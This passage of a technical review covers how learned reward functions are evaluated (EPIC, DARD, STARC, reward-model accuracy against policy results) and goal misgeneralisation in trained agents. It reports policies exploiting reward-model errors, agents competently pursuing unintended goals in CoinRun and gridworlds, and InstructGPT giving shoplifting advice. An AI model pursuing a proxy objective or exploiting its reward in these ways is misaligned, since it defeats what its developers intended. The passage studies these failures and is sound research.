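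In a broader test, Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 rewards for Reacher by randomly weighting the arm's distance to the target, the size of its movements and a bonus for touching the target. Rewards at a small distance from the true one generally produced policies with high returns. Some exceptions were rewards that gave almost all their weight to the bonus. Policies trained on them did badly because they seldom found the target. Earlier experiments suggested that longer training would fix this, so the behavioural test was misleading for these rewards, which the distance had correctly measured as close to the true one.

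DARD also needs a model of the dynamics. Replacing the real simulator with a learned model barely changed most results. But Wulfe and colleagues warn that a model learned from ordinary driving might never predict a collision. Two rewards that differ only in how they value collisions could then look equivalent, unless the recorded data contained collisions.

They also partially replicated Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment, though they report that they couldn't reproduce the original returns exactly. Their regression reward had an even smaller EPIC distance, about 0.015, but its policies scored −8.0, against −4.7 for the true reward. DARD did badly in this maze, giving the same reward a distance of 0.20, because each step was so short that neighbouring rewards were almost equal. Making the steps five times longer reduced the distance to 0.02.

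### A comparison of 223 measures

Skalse and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments to test STARC. They generated 192 random environments with 32 states and four actions, and compared 256 pairs of rewards in each, 49,152 pairs in all. Two rewards drawn at random are nearly always unrelated, so the researchers also blended each pair in 16 steps to obtain rewards at a range of distances. For every pair, they computed how much an optimal policy for one reward would lose under the other, as a share of the most it could lose, and averaged the two directions.

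They then correlated this regret with 223 measures, one of which was regret itself. The measures differ in what they remove before comparing two rewards, and in how they calculate size and distance. The correlations with Euclidean distance throughout were as follows.

| What the measure removes | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.304 |
| Scale | 0.618 |
| Scale and shaping, ignoring the dynamics (EPIC) | 0.778 |
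| Scale and shaping, using the dynamics (DARD) | 0.782 |
| Scale, shaping and redistribution (STARC) | 0.856 |

As the theory predicts, a measure becomes a better guide to behaviour with each harmless change it is designed to ignore. But the sizes of the gains depend partly on how the simulations were set up. Skalse and colleagues rescaled about 70 per cent of the random rewards and shaped about half. With less rescaling and shaping, the measures that ignore these changes would have had a smaller advantage.

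STARC outperformed EPIC and DARD, but its lead is smaller than the table suggests. When the rest of the calculation was the same, STARC's canonical form beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 comparisons. But a version of DARD with different norms reached a correlation of 0.861, and the best measure, at 0.876, removed shaping without removing redistribution. That measure gave likely steps more weight, which may have had a similar effect to removing redistribution. The normalised versions of STARC ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, although they are all equivalent up to constant factors. One badly matched combination based on EPIC's canonical form reached only 0.052.

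Even a perfect STARC distance would not correlate perfectly with this regret, because STARC covers switches between any two policies, while the experiment included only optimal policies.

A more serious limit is that Skalse and colleagues measured the distance and the regret in the same environment. STARC used the exact dynamics, while EPIC gave equal weight to every combination of state, action and next state, though each action could realistically lead to only about five of the 32 states. This setting should favour STARC. A fair test of EPIC's main claimed advantage would measure the distance, then change the dynamics before measuring regret.

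### A true distance of zero that came out near 0.9

One can compute a STARC distance exactly in a small environment but has to estimate it from samples in a large one. Skalse and colleagues tried estimating it in Reacher, where states and actions are continuous. Their scale ran from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for exact opposites.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
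| The true reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward that also pays for approaching a second target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but the first should be 0. Skalse and colleagues think its estimate is too high because it adds up absolute values, so errors in either direction increase it. That can't be the whole explanation, since the last distance should be 2 and its estimate is too low. The noise seems to pull every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards.

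They say, correctly, that this isn't a fundamental problem for ranking rewards, but it is a problem for using STARC's guarantee, which depends on the size of the distance. An evaluator who saw a distance of 0.90 for a single learned reward could not tell whether that reward was harmless. The evaluator could partly remedy this by first measuring the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, which should be zero, to see what value the measurement gives in that environment.

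### Training a new policy from scratch

The adversarial rewards in PointMaze worked for the policies trained alongside them but failed for new ones. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found the same failure in preference learning. In this method, a policy acts, a judge compares clips of its behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, the policy trains on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. McKinney and colleagues call this policy the sampler. To test the finished reward, they froze it and trained a new policy on it, the relearner.

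They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A simulated judge based on the true reward always made 2,000 comparisons. They varied how long the sampler trained between comparisons, so that its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps. At each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

The samplers improved with more training but the relearners got worse, so a developer who judged the rewards by the samplers would have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

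McKinney and colleagues suggest that the data explain this. A sampler that trains for longer soon runs well, so nearly all of its clips show good running. The reward model learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but it gets few examples of a runner improving from bad to good. A new policy starts out running badly, which is the behaviour the reward model has learned least about. They present this as a hypothesis, and it fits the data sets, in which clips from the eight-million-step runs clustered at high rewards while those from the one-million-step runs were spread more evenly.

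A second experiment shows the mechanism more directly, using a grid with two halves joined by a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. Samplers mostly stayed inside, so the reward model had little data about the outside and sometimes gave squares there very high rewards by mistake. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, earning nearly nothing.

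McKinney and colleagues then averaged the rewards of five networks. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers performed about the same as before. Averaging helps because the five networks make different mistakes where there is no data. If the mistakes were independent, averaging would shrink them by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but it would not reduce a mistake that all five shared.

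They argue that if only the sampler works, the method has learned a policy from preferences, and the reward was just a training aid. That may be fine for someone who wants a single policy for a single environment, but it isn't for someone who plans to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different kind of agent.

Retraining and distance can also conflict in the opposite direction. In a simple ten-by-ten grid, the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 training steps, but agents retrained on the learned reward did no worse. The reward had changed in ways that didn't matter for reaching the goal in that grid.

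### Two measures from robotics

Robotics researchers usually write a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from people, and learn the weights by asking someone to compare possible movements. They have mostly evaluated the result by comparing the learned weights with the true ones or by measuring how much true reward the resulting movements earn. In 2022 Nils Wilde and Javier Alonso-Mora reviewed both kinds of measure in *Do We Use the Right Measure?* Their worst-case analysis shows that both can fail to indicate how good the robot's learned behaviour is.

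A robot can learn almost exactly the right weights and still make the wrong choice. Suppose the true weights on two features are 0.71 and 0.70, and the robot learns 0.70 and 0.71. The cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, a common measure, is 0.9999. The robot must choose between a route that scores 100 on the first feature and 0 on the second, and a route with the scores reversed. The first is truly worth 71 and the second 70, but the robot takes the second. This is the worst choice available, although it loses only 1 point. Conversely, if all the available routes keep the same distance from people, the weight on distance can be completely wrong without affecting the choice.

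Comparing the reward earned avoids both problems, but only for the routes in the test.

### Learning only what affects behaviour

Questions that distinguish between sets of weights waste people's time if those sets lead to the same behaviour. The standard method picks the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights the most, so it gives as much priority to a weight that affects almost no decisions as to one that affects nearly all of them. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning the reward only up to a chosen kind of equivalence.

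The designer first picks a function f that says how well two rewards agree. The robot has a set of candidate rewards with probabilities, which it updates after every answer. It chooses the question that is expected to maximise

E[f(R, R′)]

where R and R′ are two rewards drawn independently from the updated candidates. Nobody can calculate agreement with the true reward, since it is unknown, so agreement between candidates stands in for it.

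Suppose the robot in the building with three rooms knows that A is the best room but has no idea whether the user prefers B or C. If f is the chance that two candidates rank the rooms in the same order, f is one half. Asking a reliable user to choose between B and C raises f to 1, while asking about A and B does not change it. But if f is instead the chance that two candidates send the robot the same way from the hall, it is already 1. The robot would stop asking, and if someone then locked the corridor, it would have an even chance of walking into C.

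The choice of f therefore determines which errors the robot will never look for. Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f, which compare two rewards by whether they predict the same answers to a set of comparisons, by their EPIC distance, or by whether they give similar preferences over a set of movements. The comparisons or movements can come from the setting where the robot will work, even if people answer questions about a different one, such as a simulator.

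An earlier method by Wilde and colleagues aims at behaviour more directly. It looks for two plausible rewards whose best movements would each score badly under the other reward, and asks the person to compare the two movements. This finds good movements faster than reducing uncertainty about the weights does, but the robot has to work out the best movement for each candidate reward, which is often impractical. Ellis and colleagues' method needs only samples of candidate rewards and a way to compute f.

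The method was tested in a synthetic environment, with a simulated assistive robot that had to transfer its reward to a new setting, and on language data. The reported improvement over the standard method in learning rewards that transfer well was at most 85 per cent. One weakness is that the designer has to know roughly where the robot will work. Another is that the candidates, like clusters of similar reward models, can agree while all being wrong.

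### What a known reward leaves out

Simulated judges answer exactly as the learning algorithm assumes. In McKinney and colleagues' experiments, the judge compared clips by adding up the true rewards in each, with random errors of the form the reward model assumed. Such a judge can't make the error Marklund and colleagues describe, in which people give credit for where a clip ends. A method could therefore do well in all of these simulations and still learn the wrong objective from people.

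The true rewards are also unusually simple. HalfCheetah's is little more than forward speed minus a penalty for effort. McKinney and colleagues say that methods that improve retraining at this scale, such as averaging several networks or training the sampler less, may not help at a larger scale. Stronger training algorithms could also change the results, since they are more likely to find behaviour that the learned reward wrongly scores highly.

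Only one of these tests of the distances changed the dynamics between measuring a reward and using it, and it involved one maze and one new wall position. The goal stayed in place and the agent could move in the same ways. None of these tests introduced anything like room D, a new kind of state about which the user might have no view. In a simulation the true reward is a formula that gives a number for every state, so there is always a right answer to compare with.

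The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Adam Gleave co-wrote the EPIC, STARC and retraining papers, and the most independent check, by Wulfe and colleagues, found the most problems with EPIC. Newer work has added measures, such as Nyanhongo and colleagues' 2025 distance for incomplete data, but a new measure tested against a known reward has the same limits.

Nobody can write down the true reward for a system that answers questions, so step 1 of the experiment is impossible. Developers have to compare a reward model with samples of people's judgements instead.

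## Test accuracy and training results for language-model reward models

People usually judge a language model's output by comparing two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer fits a reward model to thousands of these comparisons, then trains the language model (the policy) to earn a high reward.

The reward model gives a number r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. Most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which is the usual model of noisy comparisons with the person's reliability fixed at 1. A person then prefers y to y′ with probability

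1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

When the rewards of two responses differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and when they differ by 3, the chance is 95 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

### Differences that don't matter

The formula depends only on the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt. If a reward model scores every answer to a cooking question five points too high, the extra points cancel in every comparison, so no amount of preference data would reveal them.

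They don't change the best policy either. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which they call the reference model. With penalty strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model. Five extra points multiply this by exp(5/β) for every answer to the question, and the factor cancels because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, credit this result to Rafailov and colleagues (2023). It is potential shaping in its simplest form. The prompt is the starting state and the response ends the episode, so only the starting state's score is left over.

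The difference between two reward models therefore matters only if they disagree about the gaps between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Whether the size of a gap matters depends on how the reward model is used. Suppose three answers are equally likely under the reference model, and one reward model scores them 10, 6 and 0 while another scores them 10, 1 and 0. Both rank the answers the same way, so a system that samples several answers and returns the top-scoring one would behave identically with either. But after training with β = 5, the middle answer would have a probability of 28 per cent with the first reward model and 13 per cent with the second.

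The five points are harmless only while the policy cannot influence the prompts. In a conversation, the user's next message depends partly on the last answer. If training adds up the rewards for all the turns, the policy can get a higher total reward by steering users towards cooking, so an error that no comparison of single answers could detect would change the policy's behaviour.

### Fitting scores or fitting gaps

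When the data are scores, such as 7 out of 10, the developer can fit the reward model either to the scores or to the gaps between scores for the same prompt. Lee and Kim's group asked which works better. If hard questions get low scores whatever the answer, a model fitted to the scores has to account for how hard each question is, but a model fitted to the gaps does not, because subtracting one score from another cancels the difficulty.

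Lee and colleagues prove that when the learner picks from a finite list of candidate reward functions, fitting gaps removes the error from failing to represent such prompt-only effects. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, neither fitting gaps nor fitting scores is always better. If nearly all the sampled answers to a prompt are equally good, few pairs are informative, and estimates based on gaps are noisy. In a simulation with no prompt-only effect, fitting scores had lower regret in every instance. As the researchers made the effect larger, the advantage shifted to fitting gaps.

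They also fitted simple scorers to a language model's internal representations of its own responses, using 800 training prompts and scores from three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, fitting gaps led to better response choices on new prompts. With 512, it reduced regret by 10 to 24 per cent. The same language model produced the training responses and the new ones, so the experiment doesn't show what happens once training changes the policy.

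### Low error and high regret

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of training. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response people preferred gets the higher reward. This is a behavioural standard for the reward model itself, since it measures only how often the model makes the same choices as people on a given set of pairs.

After the reward model is trained, the policy searches for responses with high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that the optimised policy produces a different distribution of responses from the one the reward model learned from, so good predictions on the training distribution don't guarantee good behaviour on the new one. Fluri, Lang and colleagues make this point in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee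 Low ...".

Suppose there is only one prompt, every possible response to it has a probability of at least p in the test data, and the average error in the rewards is ε. The errors on any two responses then add up to at most ε/p, so a policy that always gives the top-scoring response has a regret of at most ε/p. A small enough error therefore guarantees low regret. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so p is at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ and the bound is too large to be useful.

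A reward model with any realistic average error can still lead to a disastrous policy. Suppose one terrible response appears once in 1,000 samples and has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1. Every other response has a true reward of 0.5, which the model predicts correctly. The average error is 0.001, and at least 99.8 per cent of random pairs contain no mistake. But a policy that maximises the learned reward gives the terrible response every time.

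How much the penalty for drifting helps depends on its strength, β. The best policy gives the terrible response 13 per cent of the time with β = 0.1 and 96 per cent of the time with β = 0.05. The reward model and its test accuracy are the same in both cases.

Real reward models diverge in this way too. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models that act as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which have about the same pairwise accuracy on three benchmarks. Each provided the reward for training the same smaller model under the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

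### Errors in ranking and errors in size

Squared error, the average squared gap between learned and true rewards, is a natural alternative to accuracy as a measure of error. Sriraman and Block (2026) show in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that doing well on one measure does not guarantee doing well on the other. If the learned rewards are the true rewards multiplied by a positive number, the ranking is perfect, but the squared error grows without limit as that number increases. A small squared error can also come with many ranking mistakes. If one response in ten is worth 1, the rest are worth between 0 and 0.005, and each learned reward is randomly 0.01 too high or too low, the squared error is only 0.0001, yet about a fifth of all comparisons are wrong.

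They also prove that a small ranking error doesn't limit how much true reward a system can lose. Suppose there are 100 equally likely responses, and the reward model ties two of them at the top and the other 98 at the bottom. In truth, one of the top two is worth 1,000 and everything else is worth 0. If a missed or invented tie counts as half a mistake, the ranking error is just under 1 per cent. But the learned reward doesn't distinguish the top two, so a system can only guess between them and loses 500 on average. If the good response were worth a million, the ranking error would be the same, but the average loss would be 500,000.

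A small ranking error does limit a different kind of loss. The win rate is how often people would prefer the system's response to one from the reference model. In the example, always giving the good response would have a win rate of 99.5 per cent, and guessing has one of 74.5 per cent, whatever the good response is worth. For best-of-N, which samples N responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward, Sriraman and Block prove that the loss in win rate is at most of the order of

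N · ε · log(1/ε)

plus a term for good responses that the reference model rarely produces. Here ε is the ranking error. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was before, so it can magnify an error by at most that much. With an error of 1 per cent, this limit means something for a handful of samples and nothing for a hundred. Choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction, instead of always taking the top response, stops the damage from growing with the number of samples.

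Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the better goal because nobody observes the numerical rewards. That is reasonable for poems but less so for medical advice, where a dull answer and a dangerous one each count as one loss. How often people choose the worse response can in principle reveal the size of the reward gap, but at a gap of 10 they do so only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so an ordinary data set could hardly distinguish that gap from a much larger one.

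### Accurate models that teach slowly

Even a reward model with no ranking errors can be ineffective for training. Policy gradient, the usual training method, samples responses and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If a reward model gives 0.501 to good answers and 0.500 to bad ones, its accuracy is perfect, but the rewards differ too little to change the policy much.

Razin, Wang and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that if the rewards vary little across the responses the starting policy produces, both the learned and the true reward rise slowly during training. Accuracy doesn't measure this variation, so a more accurate reward model can raise the true reward more slowly. The variation also depends on the policy, so no single reward model is best for every starting policy. For example, a reward model that mainly separates rude answers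 from polite ones could do much to improve a language model that is often rude, but it would give nearly the same reward to everything a polite one writes.

### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some reward model errors improve training. They analyse which responses gain probability during policy gradient training and sort errors by their effect.

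| Error in the learned reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response gets more than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to give it |
| A bad response that is likelier than the best one gets a middling reward | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| A response gets the wrong reward, but less than the policy's starting average | Usually benign |
| A response that the policy almost never gives gets the wrong reward | Benign |
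| A mediocre response that is likelier than the best one gets a low reward | Beneficial: the policy no longer stalls on it |

In the simplest version of Shang and colleagues' model, the push towards a response equals its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. In one of their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50 per cent, and three bad ones with rewards of −1 share the rest. The average reward is 0, so the push is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 towards the best response and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 towards the mediocre one, which is eight times as strong. The policy therefore settles on the mediocre response and takes a long time to leave it. If the mediocre response wrongly gets a reward of −1, the average falls to −0.9, only the best response is above average,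 and the policy moves directly to it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start.

A test with real language models fits this account. The researchers asked a small model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for satisfying only one could lead the model to learn just the easy one. Rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both, but in about half of the runs it learned neither.

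Errors on rare responses are benign only if those responses start out rare enough for the amount of training, and the starting probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. The terrible response in the earlier example started at a probability of one in 1,000, but by the end of training with a weak penalty it made up nearly all of the model's responses.

A helpful error can also do harm later. If room B in the three-room building had the same reward as room C so that the robot learned to reach A sooner, the robot would have no reason to choose B over C when someone locked the corridor. Shang and colleagues measure success by how fast the true reward rises during training, which wouldn't reveal this harm.

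### Thirteen reward models and four policies

To test how well accuracy predicts training results, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, both to relabel the test comparisons and to score the trained policies. RewardBench 2 is a public benchmark of accuracy. The last four columns below give the rise in true reward for four of the reward models.

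| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Accuracy on training prompts | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 84.1 | 80% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 2.18 |
| GRM Llama 3B | None | 85% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 2.26 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 39.0 | 83% | 0.22 | −1.95 | 0.28 | −0.97 |
| RM-Gemma 2B | 30.6 | 78% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 2.01 |

Of the 13 reward models, InternLM2 was the best for training OLMo, but training with it made Llama 1B much worse. A GPT model compared responses from before and after training, and it preferred the trained model's response 63 per cent of the time for OLMo and less than 1 per cent of the time for Llama 1B. The reward model's accuracy on the training prompts was 83 per cent in both cases, because accuracy doesn't depend on the policy being trained.

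Across the 13 reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with how much the policies improved in training, even after ArmoRM had relabelled the benchmark. Skywork scored highest on the benchmark but was among the four reward models that produced the least improvement in every policy. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted improvement better, but the correlation was still weak.

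These correlations somewhat understate how useful accuracy is for predicting training results. For Qwen, 11 of the 13 reward models produced gains between 2.11 and 2.26, so their order hardly matters. Developers most need to foresee the collapse. The InternLM2 model does score low on RewardBench 2, but RM-Gemma scores even lower and improved all four policies.

Shang and colleagues propose a measure called harm-aware accuracy. It ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores the worse response below the average score of the policy's current responses, since training won't favour that response. Calculating this average requires samples from the policy, ten per prompt in these experiments. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. For Llama 1B, it was 85 per cent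 for the InternLM2 reward model, the worst case, which was higher than for several reward models that worked well.

ArmoRM, which served as the true reward, is itself a learned model and may share mistakes with the other reward models. When a different model was used as the true reward, training with the InternLM2 reward model still severely degraded Llama 1B. All four policies are small, and each run made two passes over about 10,000 prompts, so the results may not carry over to larger models or longer training.

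Others have tried to design better benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces. It reports that scores on its benchmark correlate much better with the results of best-of-N sampling and policy gradient training than scores on other benchmarks do.

### The same behaviour in different words

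Benchmarks also tend to describe each task in only one way. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested how rewording the instruction affects models that score a robot's progress from 1 to 5, given a recording and an instruction. They kept the 2,390 recordings fixed and wrote 21,673 paraphrases of the instructions, using other models to discard any that changed the meaning. One model scored the same recording 1 or 5 depending on whether the instruction was to pick the radish and then place it in the pink bowl, or to place the radish in the pink bowl after picking it.

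A model contradicted itself if it gave the same recording a failing score of 1 or 2 under one wording and a passing score of 4 or 5 under another. When the paraphrases switched between describing the action and describing the result, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 61 per cent of recordings, GPT-5.1 on 30 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all three. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones, and two small models trained specifically to score robots contradicted themselves on only 9 and 11 per cent of recordings. These two were also the most accurate, although they may have had an advantage because the benchmark's recordings come from the project that produced them.

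Some of this inconsistency could be harmless. If a new wording raised every recording's score equally, the change would be a prompt-only term and wouldn't affect which behaviour a robot learns. Counting contradictions can't rule this out, because each contradiction involves only one recording. Jeung and colleagues also used the models to choose the best of several recordings. Models that contradicted themselves more made worse choices, even when their average errors were similar, so the wording must also have affected the gaps between recordings' scores.

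This test can find errors without anyone knowing the true reward. But it can't show that a reward model is right, since a model that gave every recording a 3 would always be consistent.

### Judging a reward model without its policy

Whether a reward model is correct is a separate question from whether it will train a good policy. In principle, correctness does not depend on any particular policy. If the learned differences in reward between responses match the true differences for every prompt, the learned and true rewards have the same best policy for any starting model and any penalty, though training may take a long time to reach it. This standard is structural, except that it allows the two rewards to differ by a term that depends only on the prompt.

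Nobody can check a reward model on every response, and a real one will get some of the differences in reward between responses wrong. Which errors matter depends on the responses the policy comes to produce, and so on the starting model, the training algorithm and the strength of the penalty. A developer therefore can't tell from the reward model alone which errors will matter. One good training run doesn't show that the rewards are right either. The InternLM2 reward model, for example, gave good results with OLMo but not with Llama 1B.

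The most useful check is probably to collect new comparisons of the policy's own responses during training, and to repeat this whenever the starting model or the penalty changes. The check can still miss a bad response that the policy gives once in 1,000 samples, until further training makes it common.

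## Trained agents whose behaviour changes in new situations

Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong objective, can happen even if every reward in training is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes it from cases where the developer gave the system a flawed goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on many levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still got past the enemies and obstacles,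 but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

This failure can easily look like a partial success when judged by success rate alone. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time. A simple program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it 55.50 per cent of the time, because the coin is often in the way. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

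The agent kept its skills because the obstacles varied from level to level. No fixed sequence of moves would have worked, so it had to learn general jumping and dodging skills, which are as useful for reaching a wall as for reaching a coin. The coin's position never varied, so an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the right would make the same moves on every training level and earn the same 10 points. Training adjusts a policy using only its moves and the rewards that follow, so nothing in the data favours one goal over the other. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, the training environment is ambiguous between the two goals.

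The outcome then depends on inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, because they involve simpler features or produce reward more often. For example, an agent can learn to run to the right without learning what a coin looks like.

When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in testing, and higher percentages helped more. This is a surprisingly weak signal, because an agent that always runs right would miss the coin in only about 1 per cent of its training levels if it hit about half of the misplaced coins by accident.

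Varying the goal's position during training helped less. In a maze game, a mouse trained with cheese always in the top right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained mice with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, and made the region steadily larger. The mice kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese.

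An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the intended goal as if it were the goal itself. In a third game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, chests were twice as common as keys. When keys were instead twice as common as chests, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Marklund and colleagues' learned rewards contained a similar confusion of means and ends, but here the reward was correct and the confusion arose in the policy.

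### Wrong goal or missing skill

An agent can do badly in a new situation because it lacks the skill to cope or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it learned to follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a failure of skill. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose the wrong order, the agent followed that bot competently past the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included the penalties.

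Langosco and colleagues calculate the probability that an agent is pursuing a goal by comparing how likely its path would be if it were trying to reach some square with how likely it would be if it were following a rule without any goal. In a small grid, the probability was 0.9999 for an agent that still went to the goal's old location after the goal was moved, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost when it started somewhere else. The method needs a list of possible goals, and the researchers say it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

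Even in CoinRun, it isn't certain that the agent learned the wrong objective. Suppose its objective is to get coins, but it can't recognise one unless the coin is next to a wall. Running to the right would then be a sensible way to look for coins, and the fault would be in the agent's perception. The same problem arose with the robot that had the right reward but swapped the labels of rooms B and C.

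Shah and colleagues address this by requiring the agent to be capable of the intended task, meaning that it could learn to do the task in the new setting with a little extra training. An agent that soon learned to collect moved coins would pass. But the extra training might have taught it either to recognise coins or to pursue them, so passing doesn't show which it lacked before.

The most informative of their other cases is a grid where agents collect apples, avoid monsters and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, so shields were nearly always useful. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although they had been rewarded for apples and never for shields. Their behaviour lay between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields,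 so having "the wrong goal" is a matter of degree here. Agents trained in 100-step episodes met situations without monsters during training, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes.

A second gridworld shows that an agent can cause the distribution shift itself. The agent earned rewards for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While it was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it usually cut down all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. No one had altered the environment, and testing the agent before it became competent would have revealed no problem.

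The language-model cases are weaker. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could clearly do the addition, but saying that it had a goal of asking at least one question adds little to saying that it copied the pattern of its examples.

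The language model InstructGPT gave detailed advice on shoplifting even though it was trained to be harmless. It may have learned to be informative whatever the request. But its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have been wrong. Shah and colleagues accept that this case is unclear, and that examples designed to show goal misgeneralisation provide little evidence of how common it is.

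### Whether an agent has one goal

PPO, the training method used for CoinRun, trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was there. When they then made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there. The agent instead went straight through and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

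An investigator who treated the critic's estimates as the agent's objective would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour. This shows that two parts of one system, trained together on the same rewards, can generalise differently. It doesn't show that the agent had two conflicting goals, because the critic only helps train the agent and doesn't choose its moves afterwards.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested on a much larger scale whether the moves themselves fit a single goal. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them a second time with a different object. They put every agent in 276 new kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Some objects had colours or shapes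 that no agent had seen in training.

If an agent has consistent preferences, one score per object should be enough to predict its choices. Brown and Young used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit such scores to three quarters of the data. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had only ever had one object to seek at a time. The result is good evidence that a system can have something close to a single objective outside its training distribution, at least for choices between two objects in a maze.

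Knowing that the objective is consistent doesn't tell a developer what it is. Brown and Young's agents mostly gave shape more weight than colour. But Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Although the experiments used similar methods, a developer who had seen only one would have guessed the other's result wrong.

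The order of training mattered too. Agents still valued features of their first object after the second stage, even when the second object didn't share them. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's new features, so reversing the two stages could produce quite different preferences. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and they report that it works for kinds of training it was not fitted to. This is a small step towards the theory Levine asks for, which would predict goals from training.

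### Language models that pass the usual tests

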